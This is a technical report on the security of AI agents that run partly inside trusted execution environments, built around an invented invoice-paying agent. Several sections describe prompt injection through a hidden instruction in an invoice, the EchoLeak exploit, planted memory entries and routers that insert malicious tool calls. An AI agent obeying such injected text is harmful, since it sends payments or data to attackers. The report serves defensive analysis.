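# Attack surfaces of AI agents that run only partly inside trusted execution environments

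## What a trusted execution environment protects

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor or virtual machine whose memory the hardware shields from the rest of the machine and from the people who operate it. TEEs are used mainly in rented data centres. Encryption protects data stored on a disk or sent over a network, but a program normally has to decrypt data before computing on it, and whoever controls the machine can then read it. A cloud provider, for example, can read the memory of any ordinary virtual machine it hosts. The industry calls the use of TEEs to protect data during computation confidential computing.

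*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, requires a TEE to prevent outsiders from viewing the data in use inside it, changing that data, or changing the code. Outsiders include other programs, the host's operating system, its administrators, the hardware's owner, and the hypervisor, which is the software that divides one physical machine among several virtual ones. The paper claims only "a level of assurance" for each protection. The stated aim is to make an attack by the machine's owner uneconomic or impractical, but the paper acknowledges that the cost will not deter some states and academic laboratories.

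An AI agent fits awkwardly into such a region, because much of what it does happens somewhere else.

### The parts of an agent

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, defines an agent as a system driven by a large language model that carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human intervention between steps. Such an agent has five parts. The model is the trained network, including its weights. The context is the text the model works from at a given step: the user's request, retrieved documents and results from earlier steps. Long-term memory is whatever the agent stores between sessions. Tools are outside programs that the agent calls to search, read data or act, often over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The last part is other agents, which may send it messages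 or take on pieces of its work.

The rest of this report uses an invented example in which a company gives its supplier invoices to an agent. The agent runs on a rented server in a confidential virtual machine (CVM), a whole virtual machine run as a TEE. The model does its heavy computation on a GPU in confidential mode, which prevents the host from accessing part of the GPU's memory. Contracts and old invoices are kept in a document store on a cloud disk. The agent has a web search tool for checking that a supplier exists and a bank payment tool. Some invoices come from a supplier's own billing agent.

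In this arrangement, TEE hardware protects the CVM and the GPU but not the disk, the network, the search engine or the bank. The trust boundary separates the protected components from everything else, and data crosses it many times when the agent pays a single invoice.

### Closing memory to the host

The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes the basic cycle. The processor reads data from main memory, decrypts it with a key that belongs to the running workload, computes on the plain data inside the chip, and encrypts the result on its way back to memory. The key stays in hardware, where even the most privileged software cannot read it, so a hypervisor that reads the CVM's memory gets ciphertext.

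Even with encryption, an attacker without the key can overwrite memory with junk, or save a piece of ciphertext and put it back later. The second attack is called replay. The old ciphertext still decrypts, but to an out-of-date value, so an invoice the agent had marked as paid would read as unpaid again. A CVM therefore needs access control as well as encryption, and the two main CVM technologies, from AMD and Intel, implement access control differently.

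Under SEV-SNP, AMD's version of a trusted execution environment, a virtual machine that can read a private page of memory must read the value it last wrote there (AMD, 2020). To enforce this, the processor keeps a table that records the owner of each 4-kilobyte page, and it checks the table on every write and blocks anyone but the owner. Each entry also records the address the virtual machine uses for that page. The virtual machine confirms each of its pages once, at the start, so if the hypervisor later maps a different page to the same address, the next access triggers an exception.

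Intel's 2020 white paper on Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) describes a piece of Intel-signed software, the TDX module, that sits between the hypervisor and the CVM. The module runs in a processor mode that the hypervisor cannot enter, and it controls which physical pages the CVM sees. Each CVM has its own 128-bit encryption key. The hardware also stores a 28-bit authentication code with each small block of memory, so a random alteration has about a 1 in 268 million chance of going undetected. If the hardware detects an alteration when the CVM next reads the block, it shuts the CVM down. SEV-SNP, as AMD described it in 2020, lets the hypervisor read a CVM's ciphertext, since AMD reasoned that encryption already keeps the data secret. TDX instead returns a fixed pattern when the hypervisor tries to read a CVM's memory, so the hypervisor cannot study the ciphertext.

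Intel's older technology, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), encloses much less than a CVM, which contains the whole guest, including its operating system, drivers, libraries and application. With SGX, a developer splits an application in two and puts only the trusted half into a protected area called an enclave. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) describes the operating system as outside the enclave and treated as hostile. AnandP, writing for Intel in *Announcing Intel® TDX Connect Support on Intel® Xeon® 6*, says that SGX has the smallest trust boundary in the data centre, while TDX is easier to deploy, often with no change to the code. A small boundary is easier to review, but ANSSI points out that many users lose this advantage by loading entire applications into SGX enclaves through ready-made frameworks. SGX also lacks support for GPUs, which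 largely rules it out for an agent built on a large model. The invoice agent therefore runs in a CVM, where any flaws in its operating system and libraries are inside the trust boundary.

### Attestation, from measurement to secret

These protections help customers only if they can tell whether the provider has switched them on. The hypervisor could start the agent in an ordinary virtual machine, or start an altered copy of the agent. Attestation lets customers check for this by having the hardware sign a report of what code a TEE started with and on what platform. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) describes the procedure for AMD's processors.

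It begins with measurement. The hypervisor loads the starting image page by page, and a separate security processor on the chip folds each page into a running cryptographic hash. Slightly simplified, the rule is

D(new) = Hash( D(old) ‖ page ‖ metadata )

where ‖ means "joined to" and the metadata include the page's type and its place in memory. If anyone changes a byte of the image, or puts a page somewhere else, the final value comes out different. That final value is the measurement.

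Once running, the CVM can request a report from the security processor at any time. The report contains the measurement, an identifier for the chip, the versions of its firmware, and settings such as whether the host may use debugging commands. It also has 64 bytes that the CVM can fill with any data. Usually the CVM generates a new public-private key pair and puts a hash of the public key there, which ties the key to the report.

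The security processor then signs the report with a key derived from a secret unique to the chip and the firmware versions, so old firmware cannot produce the signature of newer, repaired firmware. To show that the signing key is genuine, AMD issues a certificate for it, which chains through an intermediate certificate to AMD's root certificate. Intel's chain likewise ends at Intel, but an SGX enclave on the same machine signs the reports for TDX.

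The customer, or a verification service acting for the customer, follows the chain up to the manufacturer and then reads the contents to check that the measurement is the expected one, the firmware includes the necessary fixes, and debugging is off. The verifier also needs freshness, the guarantee that a report, message or stored state is current and not an old copy.

If every check passes, the verifier sends secrets over a channel secured with the CVM's new key. The invoice agent would receive the key to the document store and the bank login. These cannot be included in the starting image because it is unencrypted and the host can read it. If the workload uses a GPU, NVIDIA's verification service checks the GPU's report together with the CPU's measurements before the workload receives any secrets.

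The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) includes attestation in its definition, so a CVM that nobody verifies does not count as confidential computing, even if its memory is encrypted. The paper also says that a measurement mainly describes the state at launch, so it does not change if an attacker breaks in an hour later. In many deployments, the measurement covers the virtual machine's image but none of the applications that run there afterwards. ANSSI finds that, as of October 2025, no cloud offering for CVMs let customers check the whole chain from firmware to application, partly because the provider supplies the first code to run and often does not open it to review. A valid report for the invoice agent could therefore prove that the right operating system started on a genuine chip without showing which payment program it then loaded.

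### Why data has to leave encrypted memory

Disks, network cards and GPUs normally read and write main memory directly, but a CVM's hardware treats them as untrusted and blocks them from private pages. The CVM instead copies outgoing data into a staging buffer (also called a bounce buffer) in ordinary shared memory, where the device reads it. For incoming data, the device writes to the buffer and the CVM copies the data into private memory (AMD, 2023). On Linux with TDX, all of a CVM's memory starts out private, and the kernel shares the staging buffer with the host at boot, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*.

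The host can read anything in that buffer, so the CVM has to encrypt data before putting it there. For a disk or a network card, ordinary disk encryption or an encrypted web connection is enough, because these devices only store or forward bytes and can do so without decrypting them. A GPU has to compute on the decrypted data, so it must hold a key and take part in the encryption, which is why an agent needs a GPU built to do this.

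Encryption hides the content of this traffic, but the host still carries it. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, the Linux kernel's account of the threat by Reshetova and Bilbao, assumes that a misbehaving host may attack the confidentiality, integrity or freshness of any data passing between a CVM and its devices. Disk encryption, for instance, keeps the contracts secret but doesn't prove that the disk returned their latest version.

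Chip makers plan to let a CVM verify a device and then give it access to the CVM's private memory over an encrypted link. AMD calls this SEV-TIO and Intel calls it TDX Connect. The hardware has arrived before the software. In February 2026, Kardashevskiy was still submitting Linux support for AMD in phases (*PCI/TSM*, 2026), and a parallel series for Intel on the Linux kernel mailing list covered only link encryption. Once the software is ready, the GPU's traffic will no longer pass through the shared buffer. The search engine and the bank will still run on computers that other people control.

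### Four adversaries

Forough and colleagues distinguish four attackers. The table applies them to the invoice agent.

| Adversary | What it controls | What it might try against the invoice agent | What a TEE does about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | No privileged software, only content the agent may read | Send a deceptive invoice or plant a misleading web page | Nothing about the effect of the text on the model |
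| Co-tenant | Another customer's workload on the same hardware | Infer activity from shared caches and timing | Blocks direct reading of memory; only partial help against inference |
| Host operator | The hypervisor, scheduling, storage and unprotected network paths | Read the model's context, steal the bank login, alter the code | Built to stop this, as long as data and code stay inside the boundary |
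| Compromised peer agent | An agent that exchanges messages with this one | Pass on a false account number from a supplier's billing agent | Can prove which code the peer runs, if the peer runs in a TEE too; cannot prove its honesty |

A TEE exists to stop one adversary, the host operator. This can be a dishonest cloud company, a single rogue administrator, or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor. The survey presents the four adversaries in order of increasing strength, which is hard to accept for the last two, since a peer agent has no control over the machine. They are better understood as four positions, and one party can occupy several, as when a host operator also sends the company an invoice.

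### What the vendors leave out

Most clearly, a trusted execution environment does not protect availability. The hypervisor still decides when a CVM runs and can pause or end it at will, so the invoice agent may pay late or never. AMD and Intel both disclaim any protection against this, and Google's review of TDX 1.5 explains that a host can deny a CVM the platform's resources.

Protection against physical attacks is less clear. AMD's design resists someone who removes the memory chips and reads them elsewhere, but AMD does not claim to stop tampering with the memory bus (the wiring between processor and memory) while the virtual machine runs. The ownership table governs only requests that go through the processor, so someone tampering with the bus bypasses it. Intel claims some protection against active tampering but none against physical replay of memory. The Confidential Computing Consortium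 counts bus monitoring among the "basic" physical attacks that confidential computing should address, so a buyer who relies on the industry's definition may expect more than the manufacturer has promised. AMD's security bulletin *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* cites the table of threats from the company's 2020 paper as the reason for issuing no mitigation.

This exclusion matters because the host operator usually has physical access to the servers. ANSSI concludes that confidential computing cannot protect data against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It tells customers worried about such attacks to find a provider they trust or use their own hardware, but still recommends enabling confidential virtual machines as an extra layer of protection.

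Side channels are observable by-products of computation, such as timing, power use or patterns of memory access, that reveal protected data. The Consortium's 2022 paper gives an example from elliptic-curve cryptography. A simple way to multiply goes through a secret number bit by bit, doubling for every 0 and doubling then adding for every 1. The 1s take longer and draw a different amount of power, so an attacker who measures either can work out the number without reading memory. To prevent this, the programmer has to include a dummy addition for each 0. AMD similarly leaves software to defend against many side channels. It also does not try to hide which program a CVM is running, on the grounds that the data are usually more sensitive than the program. This is sensible for a database but less so for an agent, because the order in which an agent's programs run may show that someone is about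 to move money.

The remaining limit is that a trusted execution environment does not stop the protected code from acting on malicious input. Suppose an invoice contains an instruction, invisible to a human reader, to send payment to a different account. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. The CVM decrypts the invoice correctly, the model follows the instruction, and the bank receives a properly authenticated order. The attestation report would still be valid, since the code is exactly what the customer approved. Forough and colleagues say confidential computing cannot prevent this, or the misuse of data after the agent has deliberately sent it across the boundary, as when it types a supplier's name into a search engine.

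## Surveys and threat models: the path of one request

Suppose a clerk at the company uploads a supplier's invoice and asks the agent to pay it. The request travels from the clerk's laptop to the rented server. The agent reads a contract from the document store, runs the model on the GPU, looks up the supplier on the web and instructs the bank. In the single-agent design that Forough and colleagues sketch, one attested CVM holds the model, its working memory, the credentials and the checks on tool use. Disks, document databases and outside tools are outside the CVM or only partly inside it.

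### Where the encrypted connection ends

The request first crosses the internet under Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption that secure websites use. TLS hides the invoice from everyone between the laptop and the computer at the other end of the connection. In a cloud service, that computer is often a load balancer, which spreads incoming requests over several servers. A load balancer that ends the TLS connection decrypts the request before passing it on. If it also runs outside the TEE, the host operator can read the invoice there.

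The white paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) covers this arrangement, in which the service provider decrypts the input and forwards it to the TEE. Encrypting the input again before forwarding it would be pointless because the provider has already had the plaintext. Such a system can still keep a model's weights secret from the provider, but not the clerk's data. To protect that data, the client has to encrypt it so that only the TEE can decrypt it.

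Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, describe two ways to keep a request encrypted until it reaches the confidential virtual machine (CVM). With TLS passthrough, the load balancer forwards the encrypted bytes without decrypting them, and the TLS connection ends inside the CVM. Alternatively, the client first encrypts the request under a second key that only the CVM can use, so a gateway can end the TLS connection as usual without being able to read the request.

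Companies offer both approaches. Google's *Prompt Encryption SDK Codelab*, a developer tutorial, sets up a passthrough load balancer in front of a CVM with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The AI company Cohere uses an inner encryption layer, Oblivious HTTP. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the TEE generates the keys and Cohere never receives them, so the load balancer handles only ciphertext.

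*Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes one such protocol. The client and the TEE exchange temporary public keys, from which both derive a shared secret that never travels over the network. The TEE then proves by attestation that it is a genuine H100 in confidential mode. The client then encrypts and signs each message and adds a nonce, a number used only once, which exposes any replay. The TEE decrypts the prompt and runs the model on it without passing the plaintext outside.

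The client has to finish checking the attestation before it sends anything. Google's example client raises an error if the check fails and never sends the prompt. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier attested gateways for language models verified only after the client had sent its data, when a failed check could no longer keep the data secret.

A client can also perform every check and still send the invoice to the wrong machine. A TLS certificate identifies the service and an attestation report identifies the protected environment, but Gu and colleagues point out that the two may belong to different endpoints. An attacker who has stolen the service's credentials and can redirect traffic may read the invoice at a substitute endpoint and pass it on to the genuine agent, so the supplier still gets paid and the clerk notices nothing.

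### Routers

The invoice agent runs its own model, but many agents rent one from an outside company and reach it through a router, a service that forwards requests to several model providers under a single account. A router ends the client's TLS connection and opens another to the provider, so it can read the whole exchange in plain text and alter the model's answer. If the invoice agent used a router, a dishonest operator could change the account number in a payment instruction after the model had written it, and the agent would have no original to compare it with.

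*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues measured 428 commodity routers and found that 9 inserted malicious tool calls and 18 abused credentials that passed through them. These figures are probably minimums, because a router can attack only after a particular tool name or keyword appears. Xie and colleagues explain that an auditor with a limited set of test requests may never trigger such an attack.

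Xie and colleagues built a router called AEGIS that moves only the forwarding code, 851 lines, into a TEE and leaves login, account selection and billing on the host. They note that the host still sees the length and timing of the request and reply, the rhythm at which the reply arrives, any failures and retries, the account, the provider's address and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process). AEGIS does not pad or delay traffic to disguise these details, so it hides the content of two requests from the host only if the requests match in all of them. The host operator of the invoice agent can see much the same information even with client-to-enclave encryption.

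### Documents that arrive protected but hostile

Even if the encrypted connection ends in the right place, the invoice can still carry a prompt injection. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single email could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without the user doing anything.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, attributes this weakness to the way most agents treat retrieved text as though it came from someone with authority. An agent should give most weight to its developer's instructions, then to those of the company operating it, then to the user's, and least to anything it finds in its environment. Chu calls this error principal trust inversion and finds it behind every attack on tool use in the survey.

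Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) conclude in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey) that an agent must treat web pages, emails and uploaded documents as hostile. They also regard the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs checking before anything acts on it. For the invoice agent, that would mean comparing the account number in every payment order with the one in the contract. If encryption ends inside the CVM, any filter for hidden instructions has to run there too, because nothing outside can read the invoice.

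The contract might also be hostile. Chu describes attacks in which someone plants text in an agent's long-term memory during one session and the agent acts on it in a later one. A forged letter announcing a supplier's new bank details could enter the document store in March and misdirect a payment in June. Saving the letter and later consulting it look like an ordinary write and read, so neither session contains evidence of the whole attack.

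### From the document store to the bank

The agent now looks up the contract. Disk encryption hides the text, but the host can see when the agent reads from the disk and how much it reads. Many agents instead search a vector store, a database that finds passages by similarity of meaning. Forough and colleagues find that no deployed confidential computing framework protects these databases, even though they may hold months of a company's dealings.

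Next, the CVM sends the invoice and contract to the GPU through the staging buffer. Benchmarks in *EnclaveX* (2026), which describes a confidential AI system, show that encrypting this traffic slows it down, though the delay matters less when the GPU does more computing per batch. The host can still observe the size and timing of each transfer. As the model runs, it keeps a KV cache, which stores intermediate results for text it has already processed. A co-tenant cannot read the cache directly but may learn something from timing. Forough and colleagues note that nobody has systematically studied how a language model's memory accesses leak information from a TEE.

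The agent then searches the web for the supplier. TLS hides the query from the host, but the search engine reads it. If the agent has a question about the invoice, it may ask the supplier's billing agent, whose answer can be false even if it is authentic. Finally, the agent logs in to the bank and orders the payment. The host cannot read or alter the order, but it can see the agent contact a search engine, a supplier and a bank in quick succession.

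| Path | Position | What the TEE or encryption protects | What stays visible or exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's laptop to CVM | Partly inside | The invoice, if encryption ends in the CVM | Size, timing and addresses; everything, if a load balancer outside decrypts |
| Attestation and release of secrets | Partly inside | The signed report and the secrets sent to the CVM | The host carries the messages and may replay old ones |
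| Agent's context and credentials in the CVM | Inside | Content, from the host and co-tenants | Timing and memory access; effects of hostile text |
| CPU to GPU | Partly inside | Content of each transfer | Size and timing |
| Model serving on the GPU | Inside | Weights, prompts and KV cache | Timing |
| Document store and disk snapshots | Partly inside | Text of the contracts | Pattern of reads; substitution of old copies |
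| Web search | Outside | The query on its way to the search engine | The search engine reads it; the host sees the destination |
| Supplier's billing agent | Outside | Messages on their way | The other agent's honesty |
| Bank payment | Outside | The order and login on their way | The bank reads both; the host can delay the order |

### Nine goals and seven systems

Forough and colleagues collected papers to find out how much of this path researchers have tried to protect. They began with a core set on confidential inference, agent security and TEE platforms, followed citations backward and forward, and then searched by keyword. They included a paper in the main analysis if confidential computing was central to its mechanism, it addressed at least one of nine security goals, and it applied to agents or to something clearly transferable to them, such as a confidential chat service. They excluded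 software-only defences and cryptographic defences that do not use protected hardware.

The survey classifies each paper by its hardware, the parts of an agent it protects, the adversary it assumes and its goals. It counts a goal as fully covered only if the paper provides a mechanism that directly addresses that goal against the relevant adversary. The survey cites more than a hundred sources, but its matrix compares only seven systems.

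Three of the seven protect a model that answers single requests. TEESlice puts the model's most sensitive layers in a TEE, CMIF places the first stage of processing in a TEE on the user's side, and TEECHAT runs a whole chat service in a CVM. The other four are closer to agents. Omega runs agents in a confidential environment, AttestMCP adds attestation to MCP, CAEC lets CVMs on Arm processors share memory, and BlockA2A records agents' actions on a blockchain.

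| Security goal | Meaning | Full coverage | Partial coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input confidentiality | Prompts, retrieved documents and tool inputs stay secret | CMIF, TEECHAT, Omega | TEESlice |
| Model confidentiality | Weights and system prompts stay secret | TEESlice, TEECHAT, Omega | CMIF |
| Execution integrity | The intended code runs in the intended state | TEECHAT, Omega | TEESlice, CMIF |
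| Memory confidentiality | Caches, histories and vector stores stay secret | CAEC | TEESlice, CMIF, TEECHAT, Omega |
| Tool-call integrity | Nobody running the infrastructure alters a tool call, and policy governs its release | Omega, AttestMCP | None |
| Message authenticity | Messages come from the stated sender | Omega, AttestMCP | CAEC, BlockA2A |
| Provenance | The recipient can trace where a result came from | AttestMCP, BlockA2A | Omega, CAEC |
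| Freshness | Reports, messages and results are current | None | Omega, AttestMCP, CAEC, BlockA2A |
| Side-channel resistance | Timing, cache use and similar signals reveal little | None | CMIF, TEECHAT, Omega |

Of the 63 combinations of system and goal, 15 have full coverage, 19 partial and 29 none. The three systems built for single requests score best on keeping inputs and models secret. None of them covers tool calls, messages between agents or freshness, and an agent that moves money needs all three covered.

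CAEC earns the only full mark for memory confidentiality, but that mark also covers less than it seems to. CAEC protects memory shared between CVMs on Arm hardware, and it would not protect the company's contracts in a vector store. Forough and colleagues say that AMD's processors could not support the same design without hardware changes.

The survey's coding is sometimes inconsistent. The matrix marks BlockA2A as fully covering provenance, but another of the survey's tables lists only partial support. The matrix marks CAEC as partially covering message authenticity, while the other table lists that goal without qualification. The description of the method does not report how many papers are in the main analysis or whether a second person checked the coding. Changing a few cells would not alter the broad pattern of strong results for inference and weak ones for freshness and side channels,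 but it might change the exact totals.

A full mark means a paper describes a suitable mechanism. Forough and colleagues did not attack the seven systems or measure what leaks from them, so a system with a serious flaw in its code could keep all its marks. They cite a 2026 attack that shows how this can happen. Many designs that keep only part of a model in a TEE reuse precomputed secret values to save time, and the attack exploits this reuse to recover the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model in about six minutes.

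### Threat models that start elsewhere

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's white paper, the model's owner, the data's owner and the provider of the inference service each treat the other two as possible attackers. An attacker may control the network, the storage and every machine outside the TEE. This attacker resembles the host operator in Forough and colleagues' survey, but the white paper covers in more detail how a well-designed TEE can fail because of the way people build and run the service around it.

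It separates systemic risks, which come with the processor, GPU, hypervisor or cryptography, from introduced risks, which builders add themselves. Builders can defend against systemic risks by watching for newly disclosed flaws and installing patches promptly. Introduced risks require security reviews and test attacks on the finished system. Examples of introduced risks are leaving a TEE in debug mode, making errors in the code that reads incoming data, and letting a retired TEE with a known flaw remain authorized to obtain keys. An attacker could restart the retired TEE, break into it and use it to decrypt current data.

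Key management is the most awkward of these for the invoice agent. Cloud providers offer services that hold encryption keys and release them according to a policy, for example only to a TEE with the right measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an intruder who takes over an administrator's account can edit the policy. Their example concerns model weights, but the same edit could release the key to the company's contracts while the CVM remained secure. Forough and colleagues' matrix has no row for key management, so it would not show this failure.

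The white paper is narrower in other ways. It covers confidentiality during inference and leaves out training, backups and the links between multiple GPUs. It treats documents fetched over MCP as confidential but does not examine attacks on a tool call such as the bank payment.

General surveys of agent security have almost the opposite emphasis. Chu reduced 1,634 search results to 116 papers and sorted them by layer (seven, from the underlying model to governance) and by the delay between planting an attack and its effect. The survey excludes the physical security of hardware. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider five adversaries (outsiders, people who publish malicious content, supply-chain attackers, insiders such as developers, and compromised outside services), but not a cloud company that reads its customers' memory. They also include the secret store and the index of company documents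 among the components that must be trustworthy, whereas Forough and colleagues consider these safe from the host only inside the TEE.

The company needs both approaches, because either one alone leaves a way to steal the money. Following Dehghantanha and Homayoun, it would restrict the payment tool and check every order, and following Forough and colleagues, it would verify the CVM before handing over the bank login.

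Surveys like these can reveal paths that a designer has forgotten, but they cannot measure how often an attack succeeds or how much data it reveals. Their counts depend on what researchers chose to publish and how it was classified. In Chu's survey, a single author did all the classification, and Chu does not claim that any count is more accurate than plus or minus one paper.

In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) separate threats that researchers have named from those they have tested. Of the 66 studies they reviewed, 22 carried out at least one attack on an agent and published code, prompts or data that others could inspect. Those experiments concentrate on prompts, memory and tools, mostly in single agents. Infrastructure is only one of the eight surfaces in the classification. Baek and colleagues caution that studies without public materials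 may also contain good evidence, so the 22 do not show everything that researchers have tested.

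## Formal analysis: attestation that is replayed, relayed or diverted

Before sending the bank login to its invoice agent, the company's software checks an attestation report that may have crossed a network the host operator controls. The manufacturer's signature shows that a genuine TEE produced the report, but not that it did so recently or that the same TEE is at the other end of the connection. Researchers study these gaps with formal analysis, in which they write a protocol as logical rules and have a program search for any sequence of messages that breaks a stated property.

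### Old reports

The host operator could save a report while the agent is running the approved code, then start an altered copy and present the saved report, whose signature would still be valid. To detect such a replay, the client (here, the company's software) sends a new random nonce with each request. The hardware signs the nonce together with the measurement, and the client rejects any report that lacks it. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as two rules. The verifier must accept only reports containing a nonce it issued, and it must never accept the same nonce twice.

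A nonce forces the hardware to sign a new report for each check, which takes time, so some systems reuse reports. Intel's RA-TLS protocol prepares the report before the client connects and includes no nonce. HTTPA, which adds attestation to secure web connections, lets the client cache the result. Gu and colleagues compared 14 configurations of such protocols, including their own. Six tie attestation to a long-lived key, six to a key the operator renews from time to time, and only two to the current connection.

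A nonce offers little protection if an attacker steals a long-lived key. The attacker can ask the genuine machine for a new report on that key, with the client's nonce in it, and then use the key on a different machine. The report is fresh, but nothing ties it to the connection on which the client receives it.

### Attaching a report to an encrypted connection

Attested TLS is meant to supply that tie. In an ordinary TLS 1.3 handshake, the client picks a secret number x and sends g^x, and the server picks y and sends g^y. Both sides can then compute g^xy, but an eavesdropper who sees only the two public values cannot. From this shared secret and the messages exchanged so far, the two sides derive keys for the rest of the handshake. The server then sends its certificate and signs the handshake with the matching private key to prove its identity. Later, the two sides use the same secret and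 the messages exchanged by then to derive separate keys for application data, such as the bank login.

With RA-TLS, the server generates a temporary key pair inside the TEE and the hardware signs

report = Sign( attestation key, Hash(server's public key) ‖ measurement )

The server sends this report in place of an ordinary certificate and signs the handshake with the temporary private key. The client concludes that whoever holds that key is running the approved code. A draft protocol called TLS-a, which engineers submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that sets internet standards, adds the client's nonce:

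report = Sign( attestation key, nonce ‖ Hash(server's public key) ‖ measurement )

Sardar (2026), in the slides *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, sorts these protocols by when the hardware signs the report.

| When the hardware signs | What has to change, besides the application | Attacks known in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake (RA-TLS) | How authorities issue certificates | Replay, diversion |
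| During the handshake (TLS-a) | The TLS protocol itself | Relay, diversion |
| After the handshake | Nothing | None |

Signing after the handshake takes an extra exchange of messages, so in 2024 Sardar favoured signing during the handshake. Sardar later found the attacks that are now a reason against doing so.

### How relay and diversion work

A relay attack uses a genuine, fresh report on the wrong connection. If the report contains only a nonce, the sequence is short:

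1. The client connects to the attacker's machine, taking it for the agent, and sends a nonce.
2. The attacker passes the nonce to the genuine agent.
3. The genuine agent returns a new report containing the nonce.
4. The attacker passes the report to the client, which accepts it and encrypts the bank login with keys the attacker holds.

A diversion attack takes the client to the wrong machine:

1. The client tries to reach the agent on machine A.
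2. Someone who controls the routing sends the connection to machine B, whose attestation key the attacker has stolen.
3. Machine B uses the stolen key to sign a report that contains the client's nonce and the measurement of the approved software.
4. The client finds nothing wrong and sends the bank login to machine B, where the attacker reads it.

A nonce stops replay because a replayed report is old. It doesn't stop relay or diversion, because both use a report made moments earlier. In a relay, the report comes from an honest machine other than the one receiving the data. In a diversion, it comes from the machine that receives the data, but that machine is compromised.

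### What *Identity Crisis* tested

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) traces diversion to a design decision in attested TLS. RA-TLS and TLS-a both replace the server's certificate with the attestation report, so the client learns what software the server runs but not which server it is. An attacker can therefore redirect a connection to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE. One compromised TEE is enough to attack every client that relies on such a check, even if the intended server is not compromised.

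The attacks were found with ProVerif, a program that analyses protocols in a symbolic model. In this model, messages are expressions rather than strings of bits, and an encrypted message can be decrypted only with the right key. The attacker can read, block, alter and resend anything on the network. If a security property fails, ProVerif can often produce a sequence of messages that violates it.

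The model also gives the attacker some stolen keys. According to Sardar's 2025 slides, *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols*, the server's long-term key, its temporary key and the hardware's attestation key may each leak, and some of the cryptography may be weak. Each property therefore comes with stated exceptions. The integrity of a report, for example, has to hold unless the attestation key leaks or the hash function is weak. The slides give these results:

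| Property | RA-TLS | TLS-a |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the report | Holds | Holds |
| The report is fresh | Fails | Holds |
| Attestation, temporary and session keys are protected | Holds | Holds |
| The client has authenticated the right server | Fails | Fails |
| The report belongs to this connection | Fails | Fails |
| Client and server agree on all parameters | Fails | Fails |

TLS-a's nonce repairs only one property in the table, freshness. The slides propose five changes to the handshake to repair server authentication. In one of them, the server signs twice, once with a long-term key that identifies the machine and once with the temporary key that the report covers. All five changes restore server authentication, but only one also ties the report to the shared secret and the handshake keys, and none ties it to the keys that protect application data.

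### Seven ways to bind a report

A companion paper took up that remaining weakness. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, started from a version of the protocol with diversion already fixed and used ProVerif to look for relay attacks. They state the property they want as a rule about every report r:

if the client links r to secret a, and the server links r to secret b, then a = b

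The rule was tested at three levels: the shared secret g^xy, the client's handshake key and the client's application key. The application key matters most because it encrypts the bank login, while the handshake key encrypts only the client's final handshake message.

Designers have proposed seven options for the part of the attestation report that the TEE can fill in itself. Four are single values: the client's TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, the server's public key, and the early exporter, which both sides derive from the client's opening message. The other three combine the attestation nonce with the early exporter, the public key, or both.

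None of the seven prevented relay attacks. The researchers also found that attestation during the handshake can reach the second level at most, because the server has to send the report before its last message, and the application key depends on the whole handshake up to that message.

The seven failures differ in severity. If the report contains only a nonce, the attacker can forward messages without stealing a key. If it contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key to sign the handshake. The published vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, is of this second kind and has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. It affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI that runs on AMD and Intel CVMs. According to the vulnerability record, *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks*, Cocos AI bound its reports to the temporary key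 but not to the TLS channel, so anyone who extracts the key can relay or divert a session.

The researchers first told the vendor in October 2025, and the record appeared in March 2026. Cocos AI has acknowledged the findings. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft (a working document for the IETF), lists what happened to other affected systems.

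| System | What its reports contain | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Attestation nonce and public key | Vendor has published three advisories |
| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Attestation nonce and public key | Vendor has published an advisory on relay; the researchers still consider it vulnerable |
| Confidential Computing Consortium's trial implementation | Attestation nonce and public key | Archived in July |
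| Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp | TLS nonce at first; attestation nonce and public key in the updated specification | The researchers still consider it vulnerable |
| Privasys | A value not bound to the TLS session | Moved to attestation after the handshake in two packages |

The security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system at length without finding the relay attack. Sardar points out that the review did not use formal methods. Code reviewers look for mistakes in the code, but this attack works even if the code follows its specification exactly.

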